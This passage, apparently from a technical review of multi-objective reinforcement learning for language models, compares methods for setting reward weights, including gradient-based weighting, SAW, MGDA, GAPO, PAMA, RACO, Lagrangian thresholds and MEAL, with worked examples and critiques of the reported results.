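| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
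| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

If the factor cancels, the GRPO rows compare pairs of runs that differ only by chance. The gaps within those pairs, which reach 0.018 in accuracy, 82 tokens in length and 0.020 in clarity, then give a rough idea of the noise. The accuracy gains under RLOO are all smaller than 0.018. Two of the three RLOO runs produced responses about 135 tokens longer than with fixed weights.

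The method did best with REINFORCE, where it improved the average on all three objectives under both the accuracy-focused and the efficiency-focused weights. Under balanced weights, the factor was higher on average and the results were worse. The team attributes the worse results to overly aggressive updates. REINFORCE was also the algorithm whose identical runs differed widely, and the team reports only the fastest-converging run out of every three.

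The method reduced the average number of steps needed to reach the Pareto front only with GRPO, in which the factor should have no effect. The average fell from 66.5 to 64.0 with GRPO, but rose from 63.8 to 65.5 with REINFORCE and from 61.1 to 62.5 with RLOO.

### Weights from gradients

The other method, gradient-based weight optimisation, does change the balance between objectives. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of objective $k$, the direction in parameter space that improves it fastest. One training step with weights $w_k$ and learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta \sum_k w_k g_k$. For a small step, the total improvement, with all objectives counted equally, is approximately

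$$\sum_i \Delta J_i \approx \eta \sum_k w_k I_k, \qquad I_k = g_k \cdot \sum_j g_j$$

Here $I_k$ measures how much a step along the gradient of objective $k$ would help all the objectives together, including $k$ itself. The sum would be largest with all the weight on the objective with the highest $I_k$. To prevent that, Lu and colleagues add a penalty of strength $\mu$ for moving away from the previous weights. The solution has the same exponential form as the update behind the covariance law:

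$$w_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_l w_l\, e^{\eta I_l/\mu}}$$

At each step, the method samples responses, computes a gradient for every objective, updates the weights with this formula, and then trains the model on the reweighted rewards.

Suppose the gradients have the following inner products. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one gradient, and $I$ is the sum of that gradient's row.

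| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Clarity | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Brevity | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the method multiplies the weights by 1.49, 1.35 and 1. Equal starting weights become 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 after rescaling, and would reach 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 after ten steps if the gradients stayed the same. Brevity's gradient isn't zero, so it could still improve, but its conflicts with the other two objectives exactly cancel that potential in $I$.

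Lu and colleagues intend this method for cases where nobody has specified preferences, but maximising the sum of all the objectives counted equally is itself a preference, and it depends on the units. If the developer scores brevity from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, brevity's gradient becomes four times as long. The values of $I$ change to 2.5 for accuracy, 1.5 for clarity and 12 for brevity, and the weights after one step are 0.22, 0.20 and 0.58. The new scale would make brevity count four times as much even with fixed weights, and this method also more than doubles its weight.

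All the maths rewards in the experiments were 0 or 1, so the problem didn't arise there. Normalising each reward before computing its gradient would remove the units from $I$, but the units would still affect the weighted sum.

An objective can have a high $I$ even when the model has little left to learn about it. Suppose all three gradients have length 1, those for accuracy and clarity point the same way, and the one for brevity is at right angles to them. The values of $I$ are then 2, 2 and 1, so brevity loses weight although its gradient is just as large. If the developer splits clarity into two rewards that measure nearly the same thing, the values become about 3, 3, 3 and 1, and brevity loses weight faster. The choice of objectives therefore affects the weights even when no objective has become easier or harder.

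The team interprets a large gradient as a sign that the model hasn't yet learnt an objective well enough. This fits an objective that the model has almost mastered, which has a small gradient. But an objective at which the model almost always fails also has a small gradient, since there are few successes to reinforce. Noise causes the opposite error. The squared length of a noisy gradient estimate is, on average, larger than that of the true gradient, so a saturated reward that still fluctuates can keep too much weight.

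Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if, among other conditions, the learning rates over the whole run have a finite sum. This doesn't show that the weights are good. A learning rate that shrinks towards zero also freezes the weights late in training, regardless of progress on the objectives.

The derivation requires the combined gradient to be a weighted sum of the separate gradients, as in basic REINFORCE. To stay close to this requirement, the team set the clipping range to 100, which in practice turns clipping off, and kept the drift penalty out of the rewards. They also computed the gradients only from layers 10 to 25 to save time. GRPO still divides by the spread of the combined reward, which breaks the requirement, so the formula is only an approximation for GRPO.

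The method still requires a search for good settings, though not for one weight per objective. The team tried three learning rates and three values of $\mu$, each from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, so the ratio $\eta/\mu$ in the exponent ranged from 0.01 to 100.

### Results on maths problems

These are the results for the gradient-based method on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, again as accuracy, tokens and clarity:

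| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1,375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1,100 / 0.905 |
| Balanced | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

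With REINFORCE, the method beats every fixed weighting on all three objectives. With GRPO, it cuts length by about 180 tokens or more, but accuracy is no higher than with the best fixed weights. With RLOO, responses are shorter and clearer than under any fixed weighting, but accuracy only matches that of the balanced weights and is 0.010 below that of the efficiency-focused ones. That gap amounts to fewer than five problems, because the test set is only part of the 500. PAMA, another automatic method, is a weak baseline here. Its accuracy is only about 0.35 with all three algorithms, and its responses average more than 1,900 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048.

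The fixed-weight runs in this table used the settings chosen for the gradient-based method, with clipping off and a decaying learning rate. Lu and colleagues say that turning clipping off improved training, but the GRPO runs with fixed weights produced responses 130 to 190 tokens longer than the same weightings did in the hypervolume experiment, which used more conventional settings. In that experiment, GRPO with efficiency-focused fixed weights reached 0.837 / 650 / 0.970, nearly matching the gradient-based result. RLOO with efficiency-focused fixed weights reached 0.830 / 565 / 0.967, which is more accurate and shorter than the gradient-based result, though slightly less clear. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that fixed weights are just as good. Still, a developer choosing between the methods would want to compare each at its best, and in that comparison the gradient-based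 method's gains with GRPO and RLOO mostly disappear.

How the weights changed is the paper's most direct evidence about saturation within a combined run. The weight for brevity quickly settled near 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that brevity is easy to learn and needs less effort. The timing fits this explanation rather poorly, because brevity took until about step 165 to peak when trained on its own, but its weight fell early. The overlap between accuracy and clarity might explain the fall better, since each raises the other's $I$. Oddly, responses became shorter with less weight on brevity.

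None of the three baselines gave brevity a weight below 0.25. A useful control would have been a fixed-weight run that put 0.2 on brevity and divided the rest roughly as the method did. If that run had matched the gradient-based run, the benefit would have come from finding better weights, and changing them during training would have been unnecessary.

The method also reached its Pareto fronts in an average of 6.1 fewer steps than fixed weights. The average number of steps fell from 71.5 to 62.6 with GRPO, from 68.5 to 67.2 with REINFORCE and from 68.7 to 60.5 with RLOO. But each step took longer. A full GRPO run took 24 hours with gradient-based weights and about 14 with fixed weights, so even with fewer steps, the gradient-based run needed about 50% more time to reach its front.

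### Other models and a second objective set

Lu and colleagues then applied both methods to algebra problems from the larger MATH dataset. They also tested them on DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B with the three original objectives. They report that the methods gave better trade-offs than fixed weights and that the gradient-based method performed best overall. On Mistral and Llama3, clarity was near its maximum in every run, so the plots of accuracy against clarity shrink to a single point and the only visible trade-offs involve length.

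The automatic methods brought only limited gains on two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy consistently fell as responses became shorter. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models had already reached their limit on some objectives during pretraining, or that they lack the capacity to learn all of them. Either way, the methods work best when all the objectives can improve together, which is when the choice of weights matters least. When one objective can improve only if another gets worse, someone has to decide which matters more, and the team leaves that decision to future work.

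SafeSQL, the database code benchmark, is their only test with different objectives. Neither method carried over weights from the maths runs. Both achieved better trade-offs than the fixed-weight baseline, and the gradient-based one did best overall. Its success on a second set of objectives has some value, because the method can start from equal weights, without anyone choosing new ones. For the hypervolume-guided method, a person still had to choose weights for accuracy and security.

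### SAW

SAW, from He and colleagues, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean), which lets the weights follow training progress without computing extra gradients. In the example with four responses, the coefficient is 0.02 for the objective that is almost learnt and 1.73 for the one that is just starting. If those four responses were the whole batch, SAW would give the new objective 99% of the weight, and response 1 would get an advantage of 1.73 instead of zero.

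SAW computes the ratio over the whole batch rather than within each group, so that one unusually hard prompt doesn't change the weights sharply. With GRPO, it multiplies the raw rewards by the weights before adding them, while with GDPO it multiplies the separately normalised advantages. If every reward's ratio is close to zero, it uses equal weights.

The tool-calling experiment used 4,000 training examples and two Qwen2.5 models. For summaries of Reddit posts, the team trained the smaller model on 2,560 posts and tested it on 256, with an AI judge scoring quality and conciseness from 0 to 10 each. They compared SAW with equal fixed weights and with the gradient-based weighting of Lu and colleagues:

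| Method | Tool calls, 1.5B | Tool calls, 3B | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.25% | 34.57% | 14.69 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO, SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO, gradient-based | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO, SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

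SAW beats equal weights in all six comparisons, and the gradient-based method beats them in five. On tool calls, SAW's lead over equal weights ranges from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points, and its lead over the gradient-based method from 0.09 to 0.75. These are averages over four evaluations of each trained model. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. It also says that SAW alone closes most of the gap between GRPO and GDPO on tool calls. This is true of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but with the larger model GRPO did better than GDPO, so there was no such gap.

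Equal weights are the only fixed weights in the comparison. The obvious alternative is a larger fixed weight on the format reward, since the correctness reward for tool calls has six times its range. SAW brought the format reward to its maximum sooner than equal weights did, but a suitable fixed weight might have done so too.

For the summaries, both rewards kept improving throughout training, so neither was saturated, but SAW still helped. He and colleagues attribute the gain to continuous rebalancing between two changing signals. The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the test summaries, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

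SAW's clearest advantage is speed. With GRPO and the smaller model, a training step took 69.5 seconds with equal weights, 70.1 with SAW and 179.8 with gradient-based weights. With the larger model, the times were 119.3, 122.4 and 344.4 seconds. The gradient-based method needs an extra forward and backward pass for every objective, so each step takes longer as a developer adds objectives. The slowdown in these measurements was much greater than the increase from 14 to 24 hours that Lu and colleagues reported.

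The two methods treat difficult objectives very differently. Consider a pass-or-fail reward and the simplest possible model, with a single parameter that controls the log-odds of passing:

| Share of responses that pass | Squared gradient | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

Unlike the gradient, SAW distinguishes objectives that the model has barely started to learn from those it has almost mastered, and it strongly favours the barely learned ones. *DRBO*, a framework tested on writing with citations and on shopping conversations, also raises the weights of the weakest metrics. Under such a rule, much of the training may go to an objective that the model can't learn.

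The last row is a concern for safety. If 99% of responses are safe and half are accurate, SAW gives safety only 9% of the weight, even though the developer may have added the safety reward precisely to eliminate the unsafe 1%. She can multiply safety by a priority weight of 10 to bring the two rewards level, but at 99.9% safe responses she would need a priority weight of about 32, so she is again choosing weights by hand and changing them as training proceeds.

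### Adding an objective to an automatic method

No experiment with any of these methods adds an objective partway through training, but the formulas show some of what would happen. The gradient-based method multiplies the old weights, so a new objective that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero. The developer has to give it a positive weight and reduce the others to make room. If the learning rate has already decayed, the weights will then barely move, so restarting the schedule would probably be better. SAW carries nothing over from earlier batches, so it gives the new reward a weight in the first batch that includes it.

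The earlier invented example, in which brevity is added to accuracy and clarity, is a harder case. Brevity conflicts with accuracy, so a team that wanted to restore the old balance between accuracy and clarity had to give accuracy about 1.6 times the weight of clarity. SAW sets the ratio between two old weights from those two rewards alone, so adding a third doesn't change it at first, however much the rewards conflict. If 72% of responses are correct, 82% are clear and half are short, SAW gives brevity 48% of the weight. The push on accuracy then falls from 0.12 to 0.007, compared with 0.033 under equal weights.

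The gradient-based method accounts for conflicts, but it moves the weights the wrong way for this team. If the inner products of the gradients are proportional to the covariances in the example, the values of $I$ for accuracy, clarity and brevity are in the ratio 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.12. Accuracy has the lowest value because improving it makes responses longer, so its weight falls at the next update. Reducing that weight is a sensible way to raise the sum of the three rewards quickly, but accuracy is the objective that the new reward has harmed most.

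## Weights set by conflicting gradients, constraints or a learned network

The gradient-based method trades slower progress on one objective for more progress on the others. An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), searches for an update that improves every objective at once. Désidéri published it in 2012 for optimisation in general, and several teams have since adapted it to language models.

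### The shortest combination of the gradients

MGDA chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the problem and its solution are

$$\min_{0\le w\le 1}\ \|w\,g_1+(1-w)\,g_2\|^2,\qquad w=\frac{g_2\cdot(g_2-g_1)}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}$$

with $w$ cut off at 0 or 1 if the fraction falls outside that range. Picture the gradients as arrows from the same origin. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the tip of the combined arrow moves along the straight line between their tips, and MGDA stops at the point nearest the origin. There the combined arrow meets the line at a right angle, so it has the same inner product with both gradients, and a small step improves both objectives by the same amount. If the nearest point is an end of the line, the shorter gradient gets all the weight and the other objective improves at least as much. If the gradients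 point in exactly opposite directions, the combination has length zero and training stops at a Pareto-stationary point.

In the earlier table, the gradients for accuracy and brevity have squared lengths of 3 and 1 and an inner product of −0.5. MGDA gives accuracy a weight of (1 + 0.5) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.3 and brevity a weight of 0.7, and each then gains 0.55 per unit of learning rate. If the weights were swapped, accuracy would gain 1.95 and brevity would lose 0.05. When clarity's gradient is included, MGDA gives brevity 61% of the weight, whereas the method of Lu and colleagues would cut brevity's weight to 1% within ten steps.

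With MGDA, a developer can add an objective by supplying a reward for it, without choosing a weight. But the reward's scale still affects the balance between objectives, and a larger scale reduces an objective's influence, the opposite of its effect in a weighted sum. MGDA equalises the gains, so scoring brevity from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1 makes accuracy improve four times as fast as brevity when both are measured on their original scales. Adding an objective can also slow progress on the others, because adding a gradient never lengthens the shortest combination of the gradients. Accuracy and clarity would each gain 1.88 without brevity, but when it is added all three gain 0.42, unless the optimiser rescales the step.

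Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, object that equal gains hold back objectives with a lot of room to improve, and that the shortest gradient dominates the result. MGDA therefore does worst when an objective saturates. Once that objective's gradient shrinks to zero, the shortest combination is the zero gradient, and training stops even if accuracy could still improve.

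Their remedy, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its length before solving the same problem:

$$\tilde g_k=\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|^{p}},\qquad p=1\ \text{or}\ 2$$

Each objective's gain is then proportional to the length of its own gradient, or to the squared length if $p=2$. Here are the gains for accuracy and brevity in the example, before and after brevity's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length:

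| Method | Accuracy / brevity, original gradients | Accuracy / brevity, brevity nearly saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 1.25 / 0.25 | 1.48 / −0.02 |
| MGDA | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 0.62 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.04 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.88 / 0.003 |

GAPO lets accuracy keep improving when brevity has almost converged. With two objectives and $p=1$, however, the rescaled gradients have the same length, so the minimisation always gives each a weight of one half and adds nothing to the rescaling. Like normalising each reward separately, the rescaling also amplifies the noise from a saturated objective.

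Li and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model to be helpful and harmless, and scored it on 8,210 test prompts with the same two reward models that they had used in training:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
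| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives, though only slightly on helpfulness. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, $p=1$ did much better than $p=2$. In a variant called P-GAPO, a person sets weights for the normalised gradients. P-GAPO mostly did better than a fixed weighted sum of the rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

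### What separate gradients cost

A weighted sum of rewards needs one backward pass per update, however many rewards it contains. MGDA, GAPO and the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues need one per objective, plus enough memory to hold all the gradients. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 14 GB at two bytes per number. Li and colleagues save memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer.

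He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, calculate that MGDA's computation grows with $n^2 d$ for $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, because it needs the inner product of every pair of gradients. For ten objectives and ten billion parameters, they estimate about $10^{12}$ operations, compared with ten for their own method, PAMA. This difference is small relative to the rest of training, which takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so such a model uses $10^{12}$ operations on about 17 tokens. MGDA's extra backward passes and memory use matter more, and PAMA avoids those as well.

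It does so by working with advantages, which are available before any backward pass. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and then looks for the weights that make the combined advantage, rather than the combined gradient, as small as possible. The solution puts all the weight on the objective with the smallest advantage:

$$A=\min_k\ \max(A_k,\,0)$$

One backward pass with this advantage updates the model. If a response has advantages of 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, PAMA reinforces it with an advantage of 0.5. If the brevity advantage is −0.1 instead, PAMA ignores the response. In effect, PAMA takes the hand-written rule that scores each response by the smaller of its rewards and applies it to advantages.

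The shortcut comes from He and Maghsudi's derivation for a single token, where all the objectives' gradients lie along the same line and differ only in size, so the conflicts of direction that MGDA was designed to resolve never appear. They prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but its updates can vanish long before it reaches one. Suppose a model gives three responses equally often. One is helpful but unsafe, with rewards of (1, 0), one is safe but unhelpful, with (0, 1), and one is neither, with (0, 0). No response is above average on both objectives, so PAMA's update is zero. An equally weighted sum would make the third response less likely and improve both averages.

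The problem grows with the number of objectives. If the advantages are independent and each is positive half the time, a quarter of responses pass the test with two objectives but only 3% with five. This may partly explain why PAMA did so badly in the maths runs of Lu and colleagues, in which long answers competed with short ones.

In their largest experiment, He and Maghsudi trained LLaMA-2 7B to give harmless and long responses. PAMA's average harmlessness reward on the test set was 0.44, compared with −0.13 for a fixed weighted sum and −0.28 for an approximate version of MGDA. Its length reward was the lowest of the three, at 3.1 compared with 5.4 and 9.1, so the claim that PAMA consistently beat the baselines doesn't hold here. They trained the larger models only once with each method. PAMA was also the only method that dropped negative advantages, which makes it hard to tell how much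 of the gain in harmlessness came from the weights.

To add an objective to PAMA, a developer supplies a new reward and value head, a small network that learns to predict that reward so that PAMA can compute an advantage. The developer also has to check the reward's scale, because the units affect which advantage is smallest.

### Conflicting preferences without rewards

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies conflict-averse gradients to pairs of responses. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model without a reward function to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Each objective has its own preferences, and so its own loss and gradient.

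A person supplies weights $w_k$. The method, RACO, computes the usual weighted gradient $g_0$ and adds a correction:

$$g=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|},\qquad g_0=\sum_k w_k g_k,\qquad \tilde G=\sum_k \min(p_k,w_k)\,g_k$$

The weights $p_k$ maximize the smallest gain, and the constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction. With the earlier accuracy and brevity gradients and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the plain weighted gradient improves accuracy by 2.30 and reduces brevity by 0.20. With $c=0.4$, the correction uses only the brevity gradient, and accuracy then improves by 2.03 and brevity by 0.34.

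Clipping $p_k$ to at most $w_k$ is meant to stop the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about. If $p$ were 0.3 and 0.7, clipping would leave 0.3 and 0.2, cutting brevity's share of the correction from 70% to 40%. Clipping has no effect in the worked example because the correction contains only brevity's gradient and the formula restores its length.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The hand-chosen weights therefore still determine where training can end, and the correction changes the path training takes to get there.

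One test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so quality conflicted with conciseness. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise. In another test, on questions about safety, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's responses against those of two baselines on each of four models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time in all eight comparisons. With equal weights, it won more than half the time in five of the eight.

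An added objective needs a weight and a set of preference pairs. A program can label pairs for conciseness by counting words, but people or another model must judge pairs for a new kind of safety. The team also chose different values of $c$ for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

*APEX* (2026), a method for image generation, calculates three numbers for each objective, based on the length of its gradient, its conflicts with other objectives and its distance from an estimated best score. It multiplies the three numbers together and converts the products into weights.

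### Thresholds instead of weights

A developer may not want safety to improve as fast as helpfulness, or at any particular rate, as long as it is good enough. The Lagrangian method lets the developer write that down directly. One objective is left to maximise, and each of the others gets a threshold $\tau_k$:

$$\max_\theta\ J_{\text{main}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\theta)\ge\tau_k$$

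Here $J$ is an objective's average reward. Training uses the sum $r_{\text{main}}+\sum_k\lambda_k r_k$, in which the multipliers $\lambda_k$ play the part of weights. In the standard version, they follow the shortfall:

$$\lambda_k\;\longrightarrow\;\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\tau_k-J_k)\big)$$

Suppose the threshold is that 99% of responses pass a safety check, and $\eta$ is 5. While only 95% pass, the multiplier rises by 0.2 at each update. Once 99.8% pass, it falls by 0.04 per update, which increases the relative weight of the main objective again. SAW, by contrast, reduces the weight of a safety reward as the pass rate approaches 100%, whether or not the remaining failures are acceptable.

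For a new objective, a threshold in the objective's own units may be much easier to set than a weight. The effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on the scales, variances and correlations of all the rewards in the sum, so it can change whenever a reward is added or removed. A requirement that 99% of responses pass a check, or that the average response stays below 500 tokens, means the same thing whatever else the model is learning. The developer can often take the requirement from a budget or a policy, and can measure how far the current model falls short of it.

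Thresholds for old objectives also keep their meaning when a new objective is added. If the team that added brevity to accuracy and clarity had set a threshold of 72% for accuracy, the multiplier on accuracy would rise whenever optimizing for brevity reduced accuracy below that level, and the team would not have to calculate a new weight. The team would still need to know whether all the thresholds can be met together, because adding an objective can change that.

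Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses the Lagrangian method to maximise helpfulness while keeping a cost for harmful content at or below zero. In the Mistral-7B experiment, it raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02, but the harmlessness score rose only from 1.78 to 1.83, well below GAPO's. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the constraint, so the weight on harmlessness fell too quickly.

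This looks more like a badly chosen threshold than a failure of the method. The harmlessness score is the negative of the cost, so an average score of 1.78 means an average cost of -1.78, which already meets a limit of zero. Yet 31% of the starting model's responses were harmful, and 32% were after training. The formal constraint applies to every response, but a single multiplier that responds to the average can't enforce it on each one. A threshold on the share of harmless responses, say 95%, would have kept the multiplier rising.

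The multiplier can also react too late. It keeps rising until the model reaches the threshold. By then it may be far larger than necessary, and it takes a while to come down. Li and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary training with one reward.

### Raising the weakest

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a constraint, which limits how far the average rewards on any two tasks may differ. In its strictest form, the method maximises the reward on the worst task. Each prompt in the experiments belongs to one task and has that task's reward, so the weights determine how many prompts from each task go into a batch.

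The weights $z_k$ come from a softmax over adjustable numbers $\xi_k$, which the method updates according to a score $s_k$ for each task:

$$z_k=\frac{e^{\xi_k}}{\sum_j e^{\xi_j}},\qquad \xi_k\;\longrightarrow\;\xi_k-\beta\,z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_j z_j s_j\Big)$$

A task that scores below the weighted average gains weight. The team first used the average reward as the score, and the weights collapsed. Almost all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no training after the early steps. Their final version uses

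$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k$$

where $J_k$ is the average reward and $I_k$ is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest update. A weak task that is already improving fast now needs less extra weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the level counts relative to the improvement.

Weights alone weren't enough, because the model learns nothing from prompts whose responses all get the same reward, and some tasks had many more of these prompts than others. The team therefore discards them and draws new ones until each task has its intended share of useful prompts or it reaches a limit on new draws.

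The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC, where the model must infer a rule from examples. In tests with three and nine tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO and about 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant that also replaces uninformative prompts. In the nine-task test, a higher $\lambda$ raised accuracy on the worst task but lowered average accuracy.

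In the same test, the team also trained the model on one family of puzzles after another, which is close to adding tasks one at a time. The model tended to forget the earlier families, and its worst-task accuracy reached at most 41.1%, compared with 46.3% for joint training with adaptive weights. A developer who adds a task to this method therefore has to keep the old prompts in the mixture and supply new prompts, with a reward based on answers that a program can check. Ramesh and colleagues say that their method aims at robustness only within the training mixture, and they leave tasks outside it to future work.

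Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply the worst-case idea while the model writes and leave the model itself unchanged. At each step, the model proposes $K$ possible continuations $z_i$, each a block of tokens. For every objective $g$, a trained value function $V_g$ predicts the final reward that each continuation would lead to. The method then looks for the least favourable weights:

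$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big]$$

Son and colleagues' method starts from equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each one by an exponential factor, which shrinks the weights of objectives with high predicted rewards more than the others. It then picks the continuation with the highest weighted sum of predicted rewards. As $\lambda$ increases, the weights go from being spread across objectives to being concentrated on a single one. Son and colleagues tested the method with up to ten objectives and report higher worst-case rewards than the baselines.

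However, its worst case is still a weighted average of the objectives. If the continuations are the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer from the earlier example, with values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the least favourable weights are equal. The full answer and the refusal then both score 0.5 and the partial answer scores 0.4, so the method picks either the full answer or the refusal, which leaves one objective with a value of 0.

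To add an objective, the developer needs a reward and trains a new value function on the base model's responses. This is less work than retraining the language model, and no one has to choose a weight.

### When the weakest objective cannot improve

Extra weight on a task is useful only if it leads to progress. It may not if the task is too hard for the model, its reward is faulty, or its best possible score is lower than the others'. If a new task has a ceiling of 40% and the old ones are all above 60%, strict worst-case training will keep favouring the new task even after it reaches its ceiling.

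The improvement term of Ramesh and colleagues makes this worse. It gives less weight to a weak task that is catching up, but a task that is weak and stuck scores low on both terms, so it gains weight. If the model never solves any of the task's prompts, the sampler also discards them all and keeps drawing replacements until it reaches the limit, which uses computing time without training the model. A developer would need a rule that detects a stuck task and caps its weight, and any such rule risks capping a task that is only slow to improve.

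When each response receives several rewards, a stuck objective, like a saturated one, harms GRPO training only if its reward still varies between responses. If it does, training follows noise or favours responses that score slightly better on the stuck objective and worse on the others.

The Lagrangian method has the same weakness when a threshold is out of reach. With a constant shortfall of 4 percentage points and the step size from before, the multiplier rises by 20 in 100 updates, which leaves the main objective with less than 5% of the total weight. The developer can at least see which threshold to reconsider, because its multiplier rises steadily. The decoding method of Son and colleagues can't use up training time on an unattainable objective, but if all the continuations are about equally bad on that objective, small errors in the value function may determine which one the method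 picks.

Someone also has to make the objectives comparable before a method can find the weakest. Accuracies on two puzzles at least share a scale, but an average length of 600 tokens and a safety rate of 95% have to be converted to one, and the choice of conversion can decide which counts as worse.

### Weights predicted from the prompt

All the methods so far adjust weights by a formula, whereas *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict them. Its method, MEAL, has a small language model that takes the prompt and outputs $K$ weights that sum to one. Harmlessness could then get more weight for a question about medicines than for a request for a joke. A projection layer turns the weights into a vector, which the main language model adds to its internal state just before it computes next-token probabilities.

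In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts with the predicted weights, separate reward models score the answers, and the method keeps the top 70%. It then runs two loops. In the inner loop, the weight network stays fixed while training makes the selected answers more probable given their weights. In the outer loop, the language model and projection layer stay fixed while the weight network learns from two signals. One is how probable its weights made the selected answers. The other is how close they came to reference weights computed from the reward scores:

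$$\tilde w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{r_l/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.5$$

An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness gets reference weights of 0.83 and 0.17. The larger weight goes to the objective the answer already does well on, whereas worst-case weighting would favour harmlessness. The weights also depend on how each reward model is calibrated. If one model gives every answer 1 point more, its objective's weight rises about 7.4-fold relative to the others.

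To test whether the network was needed, Xu and colleagues took the weights directly from the reward scores, and the results were worse than with random weights. They regard this as evidence against fixed targets, but it is also a reason to doubt that the scores are a good guide for the network.

The experiments used two tasks with three rewards each. A model with 0.6 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and one with 4 billion answered users' questions. On 2,000 test prompts for each task, MEAL's trade-offs were mostly better than those of earlier methods, but it roughly tied with a method that merges separately trained models on the two measures of summary quality. The team set a range of weights themselves, so the results show how well the model follows given weights but provide little evidence about whether the network predicts good ones.

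The weights also affect the model in a fairly crude way. For a given set of weights, the model adds the same vector at every position, which raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens by the same amount throughout the response. This can make the response more likely to start with an apology, which may influence the rest of the text, but the weights can't directly change how the model processes the prompt.

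MEAL can predict weights for new prompts, but only for the $K$ objectives in its training. The weight network has $K$ outputs, and the projection layer accepts $K$ inputs. Enlarging both layers by one would add untrained connections, and the network would not have learned how much weight to take from the old objectives. To add safety to a set of three objectives, a developer would have to supply a safety reward, score new responses on all four objectives and run both loops again.

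## Automatic weights and a fixed sum compared on the same models

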